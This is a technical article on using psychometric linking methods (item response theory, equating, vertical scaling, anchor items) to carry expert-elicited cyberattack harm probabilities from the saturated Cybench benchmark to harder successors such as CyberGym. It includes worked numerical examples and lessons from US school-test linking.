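# Linking a harder AI benchmark to a saturated one, and carrying harm probabilities across the link

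## Why harm probabilities lose their footing when a benchmark saturates

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called items, with a rule for marking the answers. Developers run a model on the items and publish the share it solves. Researchers who study the dangers of AI treat these scores as evidence of what a model could help someone do. For example, a model that solves hard hacking puzzles might also help a criminal write malware. A score of 60% on the puzzles does not give the probability of such harm, so some researchers have asked experts how likely a stated harm, or one step towards it, would be if a model reached a given score. The resulting list of scores and probabilities is a harm table.

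A harm table is useful for as long as models get the scores in it. Once the models of interest all score near the top, the benchmark is saturated. Its scores no longer distinguish them, so evaluators move to a harder benchmark. Nobody has assigned harm probabilities to scores on the new benchmark, and the old probabilities can't be applied directly because scoring 30% on the new benchmark may take more skill than scoring 90% on the old one.

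School and admissions testing has long faced a version of this problem. An examining body sets new questions every year but wants 60 marks to mean what they meant the year before. Methods for relating scores on one test to scores on another are called linking, and the strictest kind, equating, produces interchangeable scores. The same methods could put an old benchmark and its successor on one scale, and the harm probabilities might then carry over from the old benchmark to the new one. Whether that is justified depends partly on statistics and partly on what the experts had in mind when they gave their probabilities.

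### How experts attach a probability to a score

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot that shows how a harm table is made. The pilot used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 "capture the flag" tasks, in which the player has to break into or decode a prepared piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. Cybench also lists each task's first solve time, which is the time the fastest human team needed. These times range from a few minutes to more than a day and give a rough ranking of the tasks by difficulty.

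The experts considered a scenario in which a cybercrime group sends targeted phishing messages to an S&P 500 company, gets into its systems, installs malware, spreads through the network and steals data or money. They judged only the malware step. They were told to assume that the phishing had worked and that the group could use the full abilities of a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, either by tricking it past its safeguards or by having a copy of it. The researchers also told them that the group succeeds 25% of the time without AI, an estimate from professional forecasters in a separate study. The researchers then presented five Cybench tasks in ascending order of difficulty and asked, for each one, how likely the group was to succeed if this was "the hardest task that the LLM can solve".

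The researchers invited twenty experts, of whom eleven accepted and seven answered every question in a two-hour online workshop. The experts had fifteen minutes for each task: seven and a half to read it and make a first estimate, five to discuss it in a small group, and two and a half to revise. The procedure follows the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which does not push experts towards consensus and combines their final estimates mathematically. The researchers then excluded the estimates of two experts who had misread the question. The published raw data contain a full set of final estimates from five people, as follows.

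| Hardest task the model solves | First solve time | Group A | Group B | Mean of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | 28, 28, 28% | 25.5, 25.5% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 min | 45, 35, 45% | 27, 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 123 min | 40, 32, 45% | 30, 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 min | 60, 55, 60% | 33, 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 330 min | 70, 70, 75% | 38, 38% | 58% |

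Murray and colleagues summarised the estimates as a 30–35% chance of success with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that saturates Cybench. The second range is wide because two groups disagreed, and averaging their estimates gives a number that neither group believed. Group A thought many criminal gangs have little technical skill, so a model able to solve the harder tasks would help them a great deal. Group B thought solving more of the tasks would change little, because the tasks are tidy and isolated while real malware work is messy.

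The table also has smaller problems that matter to anyone who wants to reuse it. Some experts were unsure whether "can solve" meant once or every time, at the first attempt or after several, and they answered on different assumptions. No later statistical step can remove that ambiguity from the probabilities. Some also felt that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty pushed their estimates up. The mean estimate dips slightly at Unbreakable, although human teams needed three times as long for it as for Network Tools. One expert found Unbreakable more tedious than creative and doubted that solving it indicated much about other skills.

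A larger effort followed in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the best unit of a leading state. Each one multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. The probability of success is in turn a product over the tactics that make up the attack, such as gaining access or moving through the network, which the researchers took from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods:

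P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

Here sᵢ is success at the i-th tactic and B is the model's benchmark result. Instead of one harm table, there is now a separate table for each factor that AI might change. Some tables take their rows from Cybench and others from BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws from bug bounty programmes, which pay people to find them.

The researchers also asked more careful questions than before. For each factor and each chosen task, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, a single attack model required 50 such answers, spread over weeks or months. The researchers approached 43 experts. Nine took part, and they covered one of the nine attack models, ransomware against small and medium-sized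 firms. For the other eight, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five different specialists, and one human expert checked for implausible values.

On the ransomware model, where both panels answered, the simulated experts' probability estimates were on average within 6% of the human experts'. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. Because these gaps multiply, the humans foresaw a much larger rise in total risk than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times larger. The simulated panel put the most likely chance of a successful ransomware attack at about 1.6% with the best AI of the time and 4.4% with an AI that solves everything on both benchmarks. The ranges around these figures, 0.4–15% and 1.3–18%, overlap almost completely, so the nearly threefold rise is uncertain. Murray and colleagues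 advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers from the nine models.

The experts saw tasks, but developers mostly publish percentages, so the researchers had to convert each percentage into a "hardest task solved". Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved about 20 of the 37 Cybench tasks its developer ran, or 55%. The researchers assumed that it would have failed the tasks the developer left out, which lowered the figure to 48%, and that it had solved the easiest 48% of the full list. That put it in the row for a task called Labyrinth Linguist, which has a first solve time of 43 minutes. Counting only the class of tasks that the model solved almost every time would have put it one row lower, at a task that took people 11 minutes. Even on an unsaturated benchmark, then, the row that applies to a model depends on an assumption about the order in which models solve tasks.

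In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) want to be able to say that if a model scores above some value on a benchmark, the expected yearly damage very probably exceeds some sum. A regulator can compare that statement with a limit on acceptable harm, which is hard to do with a score alone. Such a statement needs a benchmark on which models still score differently, and "unsaturated" was the first requirement the researchers listed when they chose Cybench and BountyBench.

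### How far saturation has gone

That requirement held for Cybench for only a few more months. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, solved 12.5% of the tasks, and strong models of early 2025 solved around 20%. In April 2026 Anthropic published the system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, which solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks it was given in each of ten trials. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had also averaged 100% on Cybench, but on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws in real software, it scored 0.67 and Mythos Preview scored 0.83. Anthropic concluded that Cybench is "no longer sufficiently informative" about the strongest models.

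The replacement, CyberGym, did not last long either. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) judged that Mythos Preview had essentially saturated it. The paper also attributed partly to saturation a public misunderstanding that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The two models did score alike on several benchmarks, because both were close to the maximum, but the harder benchmarks ExploitBench and ExploitGym later showed a large gap between them.

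The highest achievable score may be below 100%, because some items contain mistakes or leave out information needed to solve them. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the software vulnerabilities in CyberGym have descriptions too vague to identify them. It therefore treated 95% as the maximum score, but suspected that the true maximum was lower.

Whether a benchmark is saturated depends on the models tested and the rules of the test. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that four open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) solved only 17.5–27.5% of Cybench's 40 tasks, even with ten attempts at each, so the benchmark is far from saturated for them. *CT0* (2026), a report on a small cybersecurity model, shows the best systems rising in two years from under 20% to above 80% on a 33-task selection from Cybench, with three attempts and a generous budget for each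 task; GPT-5.5 solved 27 of the 33. *CT0* also reports results from Cybench's own second mode, which splits the 40 tasks into 171 guided subtasks. With one attempt at each subtask and a small budget, the strongest model in that comparison reached just 56.1%. *CT0* notes that this figure is not comparable with the 33-task results. A harm table that gives a Cybench score is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the protocol.

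Cybench is not unusual. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), the broadest count so far, examined 60 text-based benchmarks. It defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores don't reliably distinguish them and are close to the highest that seems attainable. It measures the first condition with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap, meaning the difference expected from chance alone. The index is near 1 when the top five scores are close together relative to that error, and falls towards 0 as they spread out. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

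The count of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. The researchers used the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate, but this makes every benchmark look noisier than it is. When they used the true number, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order but only 18% stayed in the same category. The index also does not account for whether the leading models score near the top of the scale, so a benchmark on which five models are all stuck at 30% can count as saturated. A more reliable finding is that older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to be more saturated, although the trend with age is not statistically significant on its own. Benchmarks that kept their questions secret were not visibly less saturated, but there were only four of these among the 60. Having few items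 is a particular concern for harm tables, since Cybench has 40.

### Ability, difficulty and slope

A raw score mixes two things, how good the test-taker is and how hard the items are. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that separates them. The input is a table with one row for each test-taker, one column for each item, and a mark for right or wrong in each cell. In the version with two parameters per item, the probability that a test-taker solves an item is

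P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The test-taker's ability, θ, is inferred from its answers. Calling it "ability" is not a claim about how a model works inside. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a test-taker solves the item half the time, because the exponent is zero when θ equals b. The slope, a, also called discrimination in the testing literature, sets how quickly the success rate rises with ability near b. If an item has difficulty 1 and slope 1.5, a model of ability 0 solves it 18% of the time, a model of ability 1 solves it 50% of the time, and a model of ability 2 solves it 82% of the time. With a steep enough slope, the same increase in ability from 0 to 2 would take a model from almost certain failure to almost certain success.

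Fitting the model means finding the abilities, difficulties and slopes that make the observed table of right and wrong answers most probable. These values are not unique. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each difference θ − b, and therefore every probability, unchanged. Stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match also leaves the probabilities unchanged. The analyst therefore has to choose a zero and a unit by convention, for instance by setting the average ability to 0. If two benchmarks are fitted separately, an ability of 1.2 on one can't be directly compared with an ability of 1.2 on the other, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not the same temperature as 20 degrees Fahrenheit.

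Researchers already use IRT on the benchmarks that matter here. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, estimates models' abilities in four fields, with cybersecurity items from the benchmarks Cybench and InterCode. It holds each item's difficulty constant from one half-year to the next, which puts models from late 2025 and early 2026 on the same scale.

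Often only the overall score is public, not the answers to individual items. The same curve can be used for a whole benchmark. The left-hand side then becomes the expected share of items solved, b the ability at which the expected score is 50%, and a how steeply the score rises around that point. This is exact if all the items have the same difficulty and slope. If their difficulty varies, it is an approximation, because an average of many S-shaped curves with different midpoints is flatter than any one of them and has a slightly different shape. Composite indices such as the Epoch Capabilities Index use this kind of curve.

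### A worked example

Suppose an old benchmark has 40 items, difficulty 0 and slope 1.5, and treat its overall score as following the curve above. To read an ability off a score s, turn the formula round:

θ = b + (1/a) × ln(s / (1 − s))

Experts have estimated, for each of three benchmark scores, how likely an attacker is to complete one step of an attack with help from a model that has that score. All the numbers are invented.

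| Score on the old benchmark | Items solved | Ability θ | Chance that the attacker completes the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 of 40 | −0.92 | 10% |
| 50% | 20 of 40 | 0 | 20% |
| 80% | 32 of 40 | 0.92 | 35% |

The experts saw only scores. The new third column gives the ability that the curve assigns to each score, and abilities in neighbouring rows are 0.92 apart.

In the middle of the benchmark, one lucky guess barely changes a model's estimated ability. Solving 21 items instead of 20 raises the estimate by 0.07, about a fourteenth of the distance between two rows. Near the top, one item has a much larger effect. Solving 39 items instead of 38 raises the formula's estimate from 1.96 to 2.44. This increase of 0.48 is more than half the distance between rows, and it may come from a single lucky guess.

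The method fails when a model scores 40 out of 40. The denominator of s / (1 − s) is then zero, and no finite ability fits best, because a higher ability always makes a perfect score more probable. On this benchmark, a model of ability 3 would get a perfect score in about 64% of runs and a model of ability 5 in about 98%. Both will usually get the same score, though they may differ greatly in how much they can help an attacker.

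Faulty items make matters worse by hiding the saturation. If two of the 40 items cannot be solved by anyone, the best possible model scores 38. An analyst who does not know about the faults will estimate its ability at 1.96, a plausible, finite number, even though the benchmark can no longer measure that ability.

The table stops at 80%, so a model that solves 38 items is already more than one full step beyond anything the experts considered. If more ability never makes the attack harder, the attacker's chance of success is at least 35%. That bound holds equally for a model that would give the attacker a 40% chance and for one that would give 90%, and those two call for very different precautions. Testing a new model on the old benchmark would yield full marks and the same bound.

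A saturated benchmark still contains information in how models reach their answers. The researchers who fitted IRT to Cybench gave a language model pairs of transcripts, all from correctly solved easy items, and had it compare the two solvers. They used these comparisons to predict each model's ability on harder items, and their error was 5.3 times smaller than if they had assigned each new model the average ability of models from the previous six months. The method worked less well when a new kind of model appeared. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and risk estimates are most needed when models make that kind of jump. Better ability estimates also would not add rows to the harm table.

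A new panel could give probabilities for the successor benchmark directly, but evaluators would have to find willing experts again and spend more weeks or months collecting their judgements, perhaps for a benchmark that models will saturate within the year. It would take less work to keep the old judgements and find where the new scores fall among them. If evaluators have retired the old benchmark and a new model has a score only on the successor, they need a way to tell which row of the table applies to it.

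## Deciding what kind of link two benchmarks can support

It is easy to produce a formula that converts scores on one benchmark into scores on another, because the arithmetic works on any two sets of numbers, but it is harder to know what a converted score means. *Uncommon Measures* (1999), a US National Research Council report to Congress on linking school tests, illustrated this with the extreme case of a formula connecting a reading test to a mathematics test. The formula could be calculated, but its results would be impossible to interpret because mathematics marks don't describe reading skills.

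Testing specialists therefore classify links by how much the two tests have in common, and they draw stronger conclusions when the tests share more. The types below, ordered from the strongest claim to the weakest, follow Moses's *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (2025), a chapter in a standard handbook of educational measurement.

| Type of link | What the tests share | What a user may conclude | Example |
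|---|---|---|---|
| Equating | Content, difficulty and precision | Scores are interchangeable for any purpose | Two editions of the SAT |
| Vertical scaling | Subject and similar precision, but not difficulty | Scores lie on one scale and can show growth | Mathematics tests for successive school grades |
| Concordance | Similar content, difficulty and precision, and the same population | Scores mark the same standing within the group studied | The SAT and the ACT |
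| Prediction | Only a group of people who took both | One score gives a best guess at the other, for similar people | Forecasting SAT results from the PSAT, a preliminary test |

Equating, vertical scaling and concordance can all use the same calculation, such as the equipercentile method, which matches scores that have the same percentile rank on each test. This method produces a conversion table even when the two tests are unsuitable for linking, so the strength of the link depends on the tests.

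The SAT and ACT, the two main US college admissions tests, show the limits of a concordance. In one pairing of their total scores, mathematics made up half of the SAT total and a quarter of the ACT total. A student who is much better at mathematics than at English would tend to do better on the SAT than the concordance table predicts from their ACT score. The table also differs for men and women, which Moses attributes largely to the unequal share of mathematics.

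### Why equating fails for a harder benchmark

If scores on the two benchmarks were interchangeable, an evaluator could convert a model's score on the new benchmark and look it up in the harm table as if the model had taken the old one. Specialists usually set five requirements for interchangeability: the same construct, equal reliability, symmetry, equity and population invariance. Moses adds that test-takers must take both tests under the same conditions. For benchmarks, this means the same number of attempts, tools and budget, which evaluators can often arrange by rerunning the models.

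"Construct" is the testing term for what a test measures. Two editions of an algebra exam share a construct, but an exam of bare equations and one of long word problems may not, because word problems also require reading. A harder benchmark can likewise require a skill that its predecessor didn't. CyberGym uses flaws in real software, while Cybench uses prepared puzzles, and navigating a large codebase may be a separate skill from solving a puzzle. A harder benchmark can still share its predecessor's construct, but evaluators need evidence before they assume it does.

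Reliability is the consistency of a score, or how little it would change if the same person took another edition of the test. A ten-question quiz and a sixty-question exam may cover the same algebra, but luck has a much larger effect on the quiz mark. Benchmarks of different difficulty have this problem even when they have the same number of items, because each is precise in a different range. For a benchmark whose items all have the same difficulty and slope, the standard error of an estimated ability is roughly

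standard error ≈ 1 / (a × √(n × p × (1 − p)))

where a is the slope, n the number of items and p the share of items the model is expected to solve. On the invented old benchmark, with 40 items and a slope of 1.5, this gives 0.21 for a model of ability 0 and about 1.0 for a model of ability 3. The larger error exceeds the distance of 0.92 between neighbouring rows of the harm table. Harder items move the precise range upwards, so the successor can separate strong models but measures weak ones badly. Equal reliability therefore fails by design, since a successor that was no more precise than the old benchmark for the strongest models would be no use to evaluators.

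This failure matters for harm tables because the experts gave their probabilities for abilities from −0.92 to 0.92. The old benchmark works well in that range, but a much harder successor may be least precise there.

Symmetry means that the conversion also works in reverse. If 60 marks on one test convert to 70 on another, then 70 on the second must convert back to 60. Two benchmarks can meet this requirement if each has a curve that relates its expected score to a common ability scale. The evaluator reads an ability from one curve and finds the matching score on the other. The conversion fails at the ceiling, because a perfect score on the old benchmark could correspond to many scores on the successor.

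Equity requires that test-takers have no reason to prefer one test to the other. In the psychometrician Frederic Lord's strict version, people at each level of ability must have the same distribution of converted scores on one test as of actual scores on the other. Equal averages aren't enough. For example, according to testing lore retold by the National Research Council, a weak student choosing between two equated tests should take the less reliable one, because it offers a better chance of an undeservedly high mark.

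A developer could make a similar choice between benchmarks. Suppose a regulator restricts models above a certain ability, and the developer has a model of ability 5. That model nearly always gets a perfect score on the old benchmark, but a model of ability 3 usually does too. The developer would rather report the saturated result because it hides most of the difference between the two models, so equity fails for the same reason as equal reliability.

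Population invariance is the requirement that the link comes out the same whichever group of test-takers the analyst uses to estimate it. If the conversion from one history exam to another depends on whether boys or girls supplied the data, the exams differ in something besides difficulty. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, introduced a measure of how far a link falls short, the root mean square difference:

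RMSD(x) = √( Σⱼ wⱼ × [eⱼ(x) − e(x)]² ) / σ

Here e(x) is the converted value of a score x under the link for the whole population, and eⱼ(x) is its converted value under a link that uses only group j's data. The weight wⱼ is usually the group's share of the population, and σ is the standard deviation of scores on the test that x is converted to. A companion measure averages the squared differences over all scores before taking the square root, which gives one figure for the whole link.

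Suppose a score of 20 converts to 24 for the whole population, to 26 for girls and to 22 for boys. If the groups are equally large and σ is 10, the RMSD is 2/10, or 0.2. The RMSD measures only how far each group's conversion is from the overall one, so it doesn't show that the girls' and boys' conversions are 4 points apart. Moses notes that the equating specialists Kolen and Brennan recommend also comparing the groups with each other.

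The studies in *Population Invariance of Test Equating and Linking* (von Davier and Liu, 2006) apply such measures to five testing programmes, with groups that include men and women, regions, and students of different ability. For AI models, the groups might be developers, model generations, or models with and without extended reasoning. The link to a harder benchmark could hold across these groups, but a high correlation between the two benchmarks would not prove that it does. Moses and Dorans found correlations of 0.98 or more between US school districts' average results on different tests, yet the links still differed from state to state.

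Dorans and Holland wanted a measure of invariance because there is rarely any other sign in the data that two tests are unsuitable for equating. Fisher (2001), in *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, disputes this. Fisher follows the statistician Georg Rasch, who built a form of IRT in which items differ only in difficulty. Fisher argues that analysts can find plenty of warning signs by checking how well the answers fit Rasch's model and whether item difficulties stay the same across samples. These checks require answers to individual items. Where developers publish only overall scores, comparing the links for different groups of AI models is one of the few checks still possible.

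A saturated benchmark and a much harder successor therefore cannot be equated, even if they measure exactly the same ability. Moses concludes the same about adaptive tests, in which a computer gives stronger test-takers harder questions. Their forms differ in difficulty on purpose, "which rules out equating as an attainable goal". No pair of real tests meets the requirements perfectly, and Moses describes them as aspirations. But two SAT editions fall short unintentionally and usually only slightly, while the standard error in the invented example grows nearly fivefold between ability 0 and ability 3.

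### One scale for tests of different difficulty

If both benchmarks measure the same ability, vertical scaling is still possible. Schools use it because a mathematics test for eight-year-olds is too easy for most twelve-year-olds, yet teachers want to measure progress from one age to the other. In the usual design, the tests for neighbouring grades share a block of questions. The analyst uses results on the shared block to align each pair of neighbouring grades, so the full scale is a chain of links. In another design, pupils also take a separate test with material from every grade, which links each grade's test directly to a common scale.

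A vertical scale puts results from the two benchmarks in order and shows roughly how far apart they are, but it doesn't make a score on the easy benchmark equivalent to a score on the hard one. Such a scale may be enough for a harm table. The evaluator needs to know where a new model's ability falls among the table's rows, with a fair statement of the error, but doesn't need to treat the model as if it had taken the old benchmark.

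The growth measured on a vertical scale of school tests depends on what pupils have just learnt. If schools teach division in the third and fourth grades, pupils in those grades will improve more on division questions than fifth- and sixth-graders. A link based on one grade can therefore differ from a link based on another. AI developers also concentrate on particular skills at particular times. If a generation of models improves mainly at programming, the apparent distance between two benchmarks may depend on whether the analyst uses models from before or after that improvement.

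The units of vertical scales are a further difficulty, and the testing researcher Wendy Yen likened these scales to a "ruler that bends". On many scales from the 1980s, the spread of pupils' scores shrank from lower to higher grades, as if weaker pupils were catching up with stronger ones. Scales built without IRT showed a different pattern of growth. Researchers suspected early estimation methods, tests that measured several abilities at once, and units that were not equal along the scale, but they never established the cause. The shrinkage has largely disappeared since IRT methods improved, but the spread of scores still depends on which model the analyst chooses and on whether the grades are analysed together or separately.

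If the ability scale's only fault is that its units vary in size, it still ranks models correctly, so an evaluator can tell which two rows of the harm table a model falls between. Estimating a probability above the top row is much riskier, because it assumes a unit of ability means the same thing there as it does lower down.

School publishers also have an advantage over benchmark developers because they can write the tests for all grades to a common plan. A benchmark and its harder revision, such as MMLU and MMLU-Pro in general knowledge, come fairly close to this. Cybench and CyberGym differ in the kind of task as well as in difficulty, so they don't meet the usual conditions for either vertical scaling or a concordance. Putting them on one scale requires first showing that their different tasks measure the same ability.

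### Why a prediction does not give a common scale

When the construct differs, an analyst can still predict one score from the other. The standard method is regression, which finds the line with the smallest prediction errors. Because prediction also turns one score into another, people often confuse it with equating. *Module 36 Scaling II* (2025), a teaching text from the National Council on Measurement in Education, quotes a textbook on IRT that describes equating as a procedure in which "scores on one test form are regressed on the other test form". That description is wrong, as the formulas show:

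Aligning the scales: y = mean of Y + (σ_Y / σ_X) × (x − mean of X)

Regression: y = mean of Y + r × (σ_Y / σ_X) × (x − mean of X)

The only difference is r, the correlation between the tests. Suppose test X has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, test Y has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 20, and r is 0.8.

| Starting from 80 on test X | Converted score on Y | Converted back to X |
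|---|---|---|
| Aligning the scales | 70 | 80 |
| Regression | 62 | 72.8 |

A score of 80 is two standard deviations above the mean of X. Alignment converts it to the score two standard deviations above the mean of Y, while regression converts it to a score only 1.6 above. Regressing back to X pulls the score towards the mean again, so the test-taker ends up 7.2 points below the original 80. Regression also reduces the spread of scores, giving predicted Y scores a standard deviation of 16 instead of 20.

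Pulling estimates towards the mean makes sense for prediction if the new test-taker comes from the same population as those who supplied the data. An outstanding score usually comes partly from luck or from a skill that matters less on the other test, so the best guess for the other score is less extreme. But the newest AI models are often stronger than the models used to fit the line. Regression would then pull their estimates towards the average of a weaker group, and harm probabilities based on those estimates would tend to be too low.

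The gap between the two methods disappears as the correlation approaches 1. Neil Dorans, who worked on the SAT–ACT concordances, proposed 0.866 as the lowest acceptable correlation for a concordance. At that value, regression halves the uncertainty about a person's score on the other test compared with guessing the mean, since 1 − √(1 − 0.866²) is about 0.5. The correlation of 0.8 in the example reduces it by only 40%. Even tests of the same school subject can fall below Dorans's threshold. When Virginia changed its test supplier in 1997, the old and new eighth-grade mathematics tests correlated at 0.81 in a sample of 596 students, according to the National Research Council.

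### Why US school tests could not share one scale

In 1997 President Clinton proposed voluntary national tests in reading and mathematics. Some opponents suggested that linking existing tests would make results comparable without a new exam. Congress asked the National Research Council whether commercial and state tests could share a scale with each other and with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey of what pupils know.

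The Council's committee concluded that no single scale could cover the full range of tests, and that it was not feasible to report individual pupils' results from all of them on the NAEP scale. Linking fewer tests helped little unless they were very similar. The committee's reasons were that the tests differed in content, format and margin of error, that schools used the results for different purposes, and that the consequences for pupils and schools varied.

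Earlier linking studies supported this pessimism. In North Carolina, a link between the state mathematics test and NAEP estimated statewide results well, but it needed adjustments of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups. A study of four states found that the 95% confidence interval for an individual pupil's linked score was almost two standard deviations wide. Using a harm table to judge one model is similar to using a linked score to judge one pupil. Evaluators can test a model many times, which they can't do with a pupil, but repetition only reduces the error in the model's own score and doesn't remove any bias the link has for that kind of model.

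Links also went out of date. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores improved somewhat more on the state tests than on NAEP, as teachers aligned their lessons with the state tests. Pupils with a given NAEP score then did better on the state test than the original link implied. Training AI models for one popular benchmark could make a link out of date in the same way.

The Anchor Test Study of the early 1970s, the main encouraging case, linked eight reading tests by having samples of about 5,000 pupils take pairs of them. The tests were alike enough to give reasonably comparable scores, though the relationships between them differed across racial groups. By the time the results came out, the publishers had changed the tests, so the links were obsolete.

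Researchers went on linking state tests to NAEP anyway, so Dorans (2020) restated the committee's conclusions in *Uncommon Measures Revisited*. Fisher had objected that the committee's negative findings were to be expected, because it concentrated on test content and raw scores and neglected measurement theory. Better theory might help the designers of new tests build a common scale, but it would not make an existing puzzle benchmark and an existing software benchmark measure the same thing.

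### Questions for classifying a pair of benchmarks

An evaluator can work through the following questions in order.

1. **Did the models take both benchmarks under comparable conditions?** If attempts, tools or budgets differed, the evaluator should rerun the models, or state that the link applies only to those two protocols.
2. **Do the benchmarks measure the same ability?** If they don't, only prediction is available, and only for models like those that took both.
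3. **Are they equally difficult and equally precise for the models of interest?** If so, equating may be possible. A saturated benchmark and its harder successor fail here.
4. **Is difficulty the main difference?** If so, vertical scaling is the right type. If difficulty is similar but content differs somewhat, the link is a concordance. If both differ substantially, the evaluator should go back to the second question and look for stronger evidence.
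5. **Do different groups of models give the same link?** If they disagree by more than the intended use can tolerate, the link holds only for the group that supplied the data.
6. **What will someone do with the converted score?** Finding a model's place among the rows of a harm table requires a common scale of ability. Treating the converted score as a result on the old benchmark requires equating.

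## Linking through shared questions

Exam boards often build a common scale by putting some of the same questions in two tests. Suppose one class takes a test in May, another class takes a different test in June, and ten questions appear in both. If the June class does better on those ten, it is probably the stronger class. If it still gets lower marks than the May class on the remaining questions, the remaining June questions are harder than the remaining May ones. Overall marks alone can't separate a class's ability from its test's difficulty, because each class took only one test.

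The shared questions are called anchor items. To link an old benchmark to its successor with them, evaluators need a group of newer models and a group of older models that were tested on the old benchmark while it was still informative. Linking takes five steps.

1. Collect the older models' answers to the individual items of the old benchmark.
2. Run the newer models on the successor and on a block of old items, the anchors, with the same attempts, tools and budget that the older models had.
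3. Fit an IRT model to each group's answers separately. Testing specialists call this step calibration.
4. Compare the anchors' difficulties in the two calibrations and find the formula that converts one set into the other.
5. Apply the formula to everything else in the second calibration, including the successor's difficulty and the newer models' abilities.

No model has to take both benchmarks in full, which helps if developers have withdrawn the older models. But as Moses notes, the analyst has to make assumptions about results nobody has observed, namely how the older models would have done on the successor and how the newer ones would have done on the rest of the old benchmark. With IRT, the main assumption is that every anchor question works the same way in both groups of models, so that its difficulty and slope differ between the calibrations only because the scales differ.

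### Deriving the conversion

The scales differ because the software usually sets each group's average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. Briggs demonstrates this with simulated students in *IRT Equating using mirt* (mirt is a free program for fitting IRT models). The second group had a true average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8 on the first group's scale, but the program reported an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for both groups. The shared items therefore looked easier in the second calibration, although they had not changed.

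A straight-line formula corrects for the different zero and unit:

θ_old = A × θ_new + B

A change of scale must not change any predicted success rate, and that rate depends only on a(θ − b), the slope times the distance between ability and difficulty. Difficulties therefore have to convert in the same way as abilities, and slopes have to shrink by the factor that stretches the scale:

b_old = A × b_new + B

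a_old = a_new / A

Putting these into a(θ − b) gives (a_new / A) × (A × θ_new + B − A × b_new − B), which reduces to a_new × (θ_new − b_new), as required.

If the estimates contained no error, any two anchors of different difficulty would give A and B. Real estimates do contain error, so the analyst uses the whole block. Adding B to a set of difficulties leaves their spread alone, and multiplying them by A stretches it, so A must be the ratio of the two spreads. B then makes the averages agree:

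A = (standard deviation of b_old) / (standard deviation of b_new)

B = (mean of b_old) − A × (mean of b_new)

This is the mean/sigma method. In the invented example, four items from the old benchmark serve as anchors. The benchmark's difficulty of 0 describes its overall score, so individual items can be easier or harder.

| Anchor | Difficulty, old calibration | Difficulty, new calibration | New difficulty converted |
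|---|---|---|---|
| P | −1 | −2.4 | −1 |
| Q | 0 | −1.6 | 0 |
| R | 1 | −0.8 | 1 |
| S | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The old difficulties have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.118, and the new ones have a mean of −1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.894. So A is 1.118 / 0.894 = 1.25, and B is 0.5 + 1.25 × 1.2 = 2. If the software set the newer models' average ability to 0, that average is 2 on the old scale. A model of ability 2 is expected to solve 95% of the old benchmark, so evaluators needed a new one.

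The successor has difficulty 0 and slope 1.25 on its own scale. On the old scale, its difficulty is 1.25 × 0 + 2 = 2 and its slope is 1.25 / 1.25 = 1. A model that scores 25% on the successor has an ability of 2 + ln(0.25 / 0.75) = 0.90, just below the 0.92 in the top row of the harm table. With the link, we can tell that 25% on the successor and about 80% on the old benchmark indicate nearly the same ability.

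### Matching curves instead of difficulties

Mean/sigma uses only the difficulties and treats them all as equally well known. The difficulty of an item with a shallow slope is often very uncertain, because success on it hardly depends on ability. In Briggs's simulation, one shared item had an estimated difficulty of −0.92 in the first calibration and −3.34 in the second, and the two values still differ by 1.26 after the correct conversion. Yet because the estimated slopes differ too, the calibrations give nearly the same probability that an average student in the second group solves the item, 74% in one and 77% in the other.

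Characteristic-curve methods compare these success rates directly. An item's characteristic curve shows the probability of solving it at each ability. For a trial pair of A and B, let p_j(θ) be the probability of solving anchor j according to the old calibration, and p*_j(θ) the probability according to the converted new one. The computer adjusts A and B until one of these sums, taken over a range of abilities θ, is as small as possible:

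Haebara: Σ_θ Σ_j [p_j(θ) − p*_j(θ)]²

Stocking–Lord: Σ_θ [Σ_j p_j(θ) − Σ_j p*_j(θ)]²

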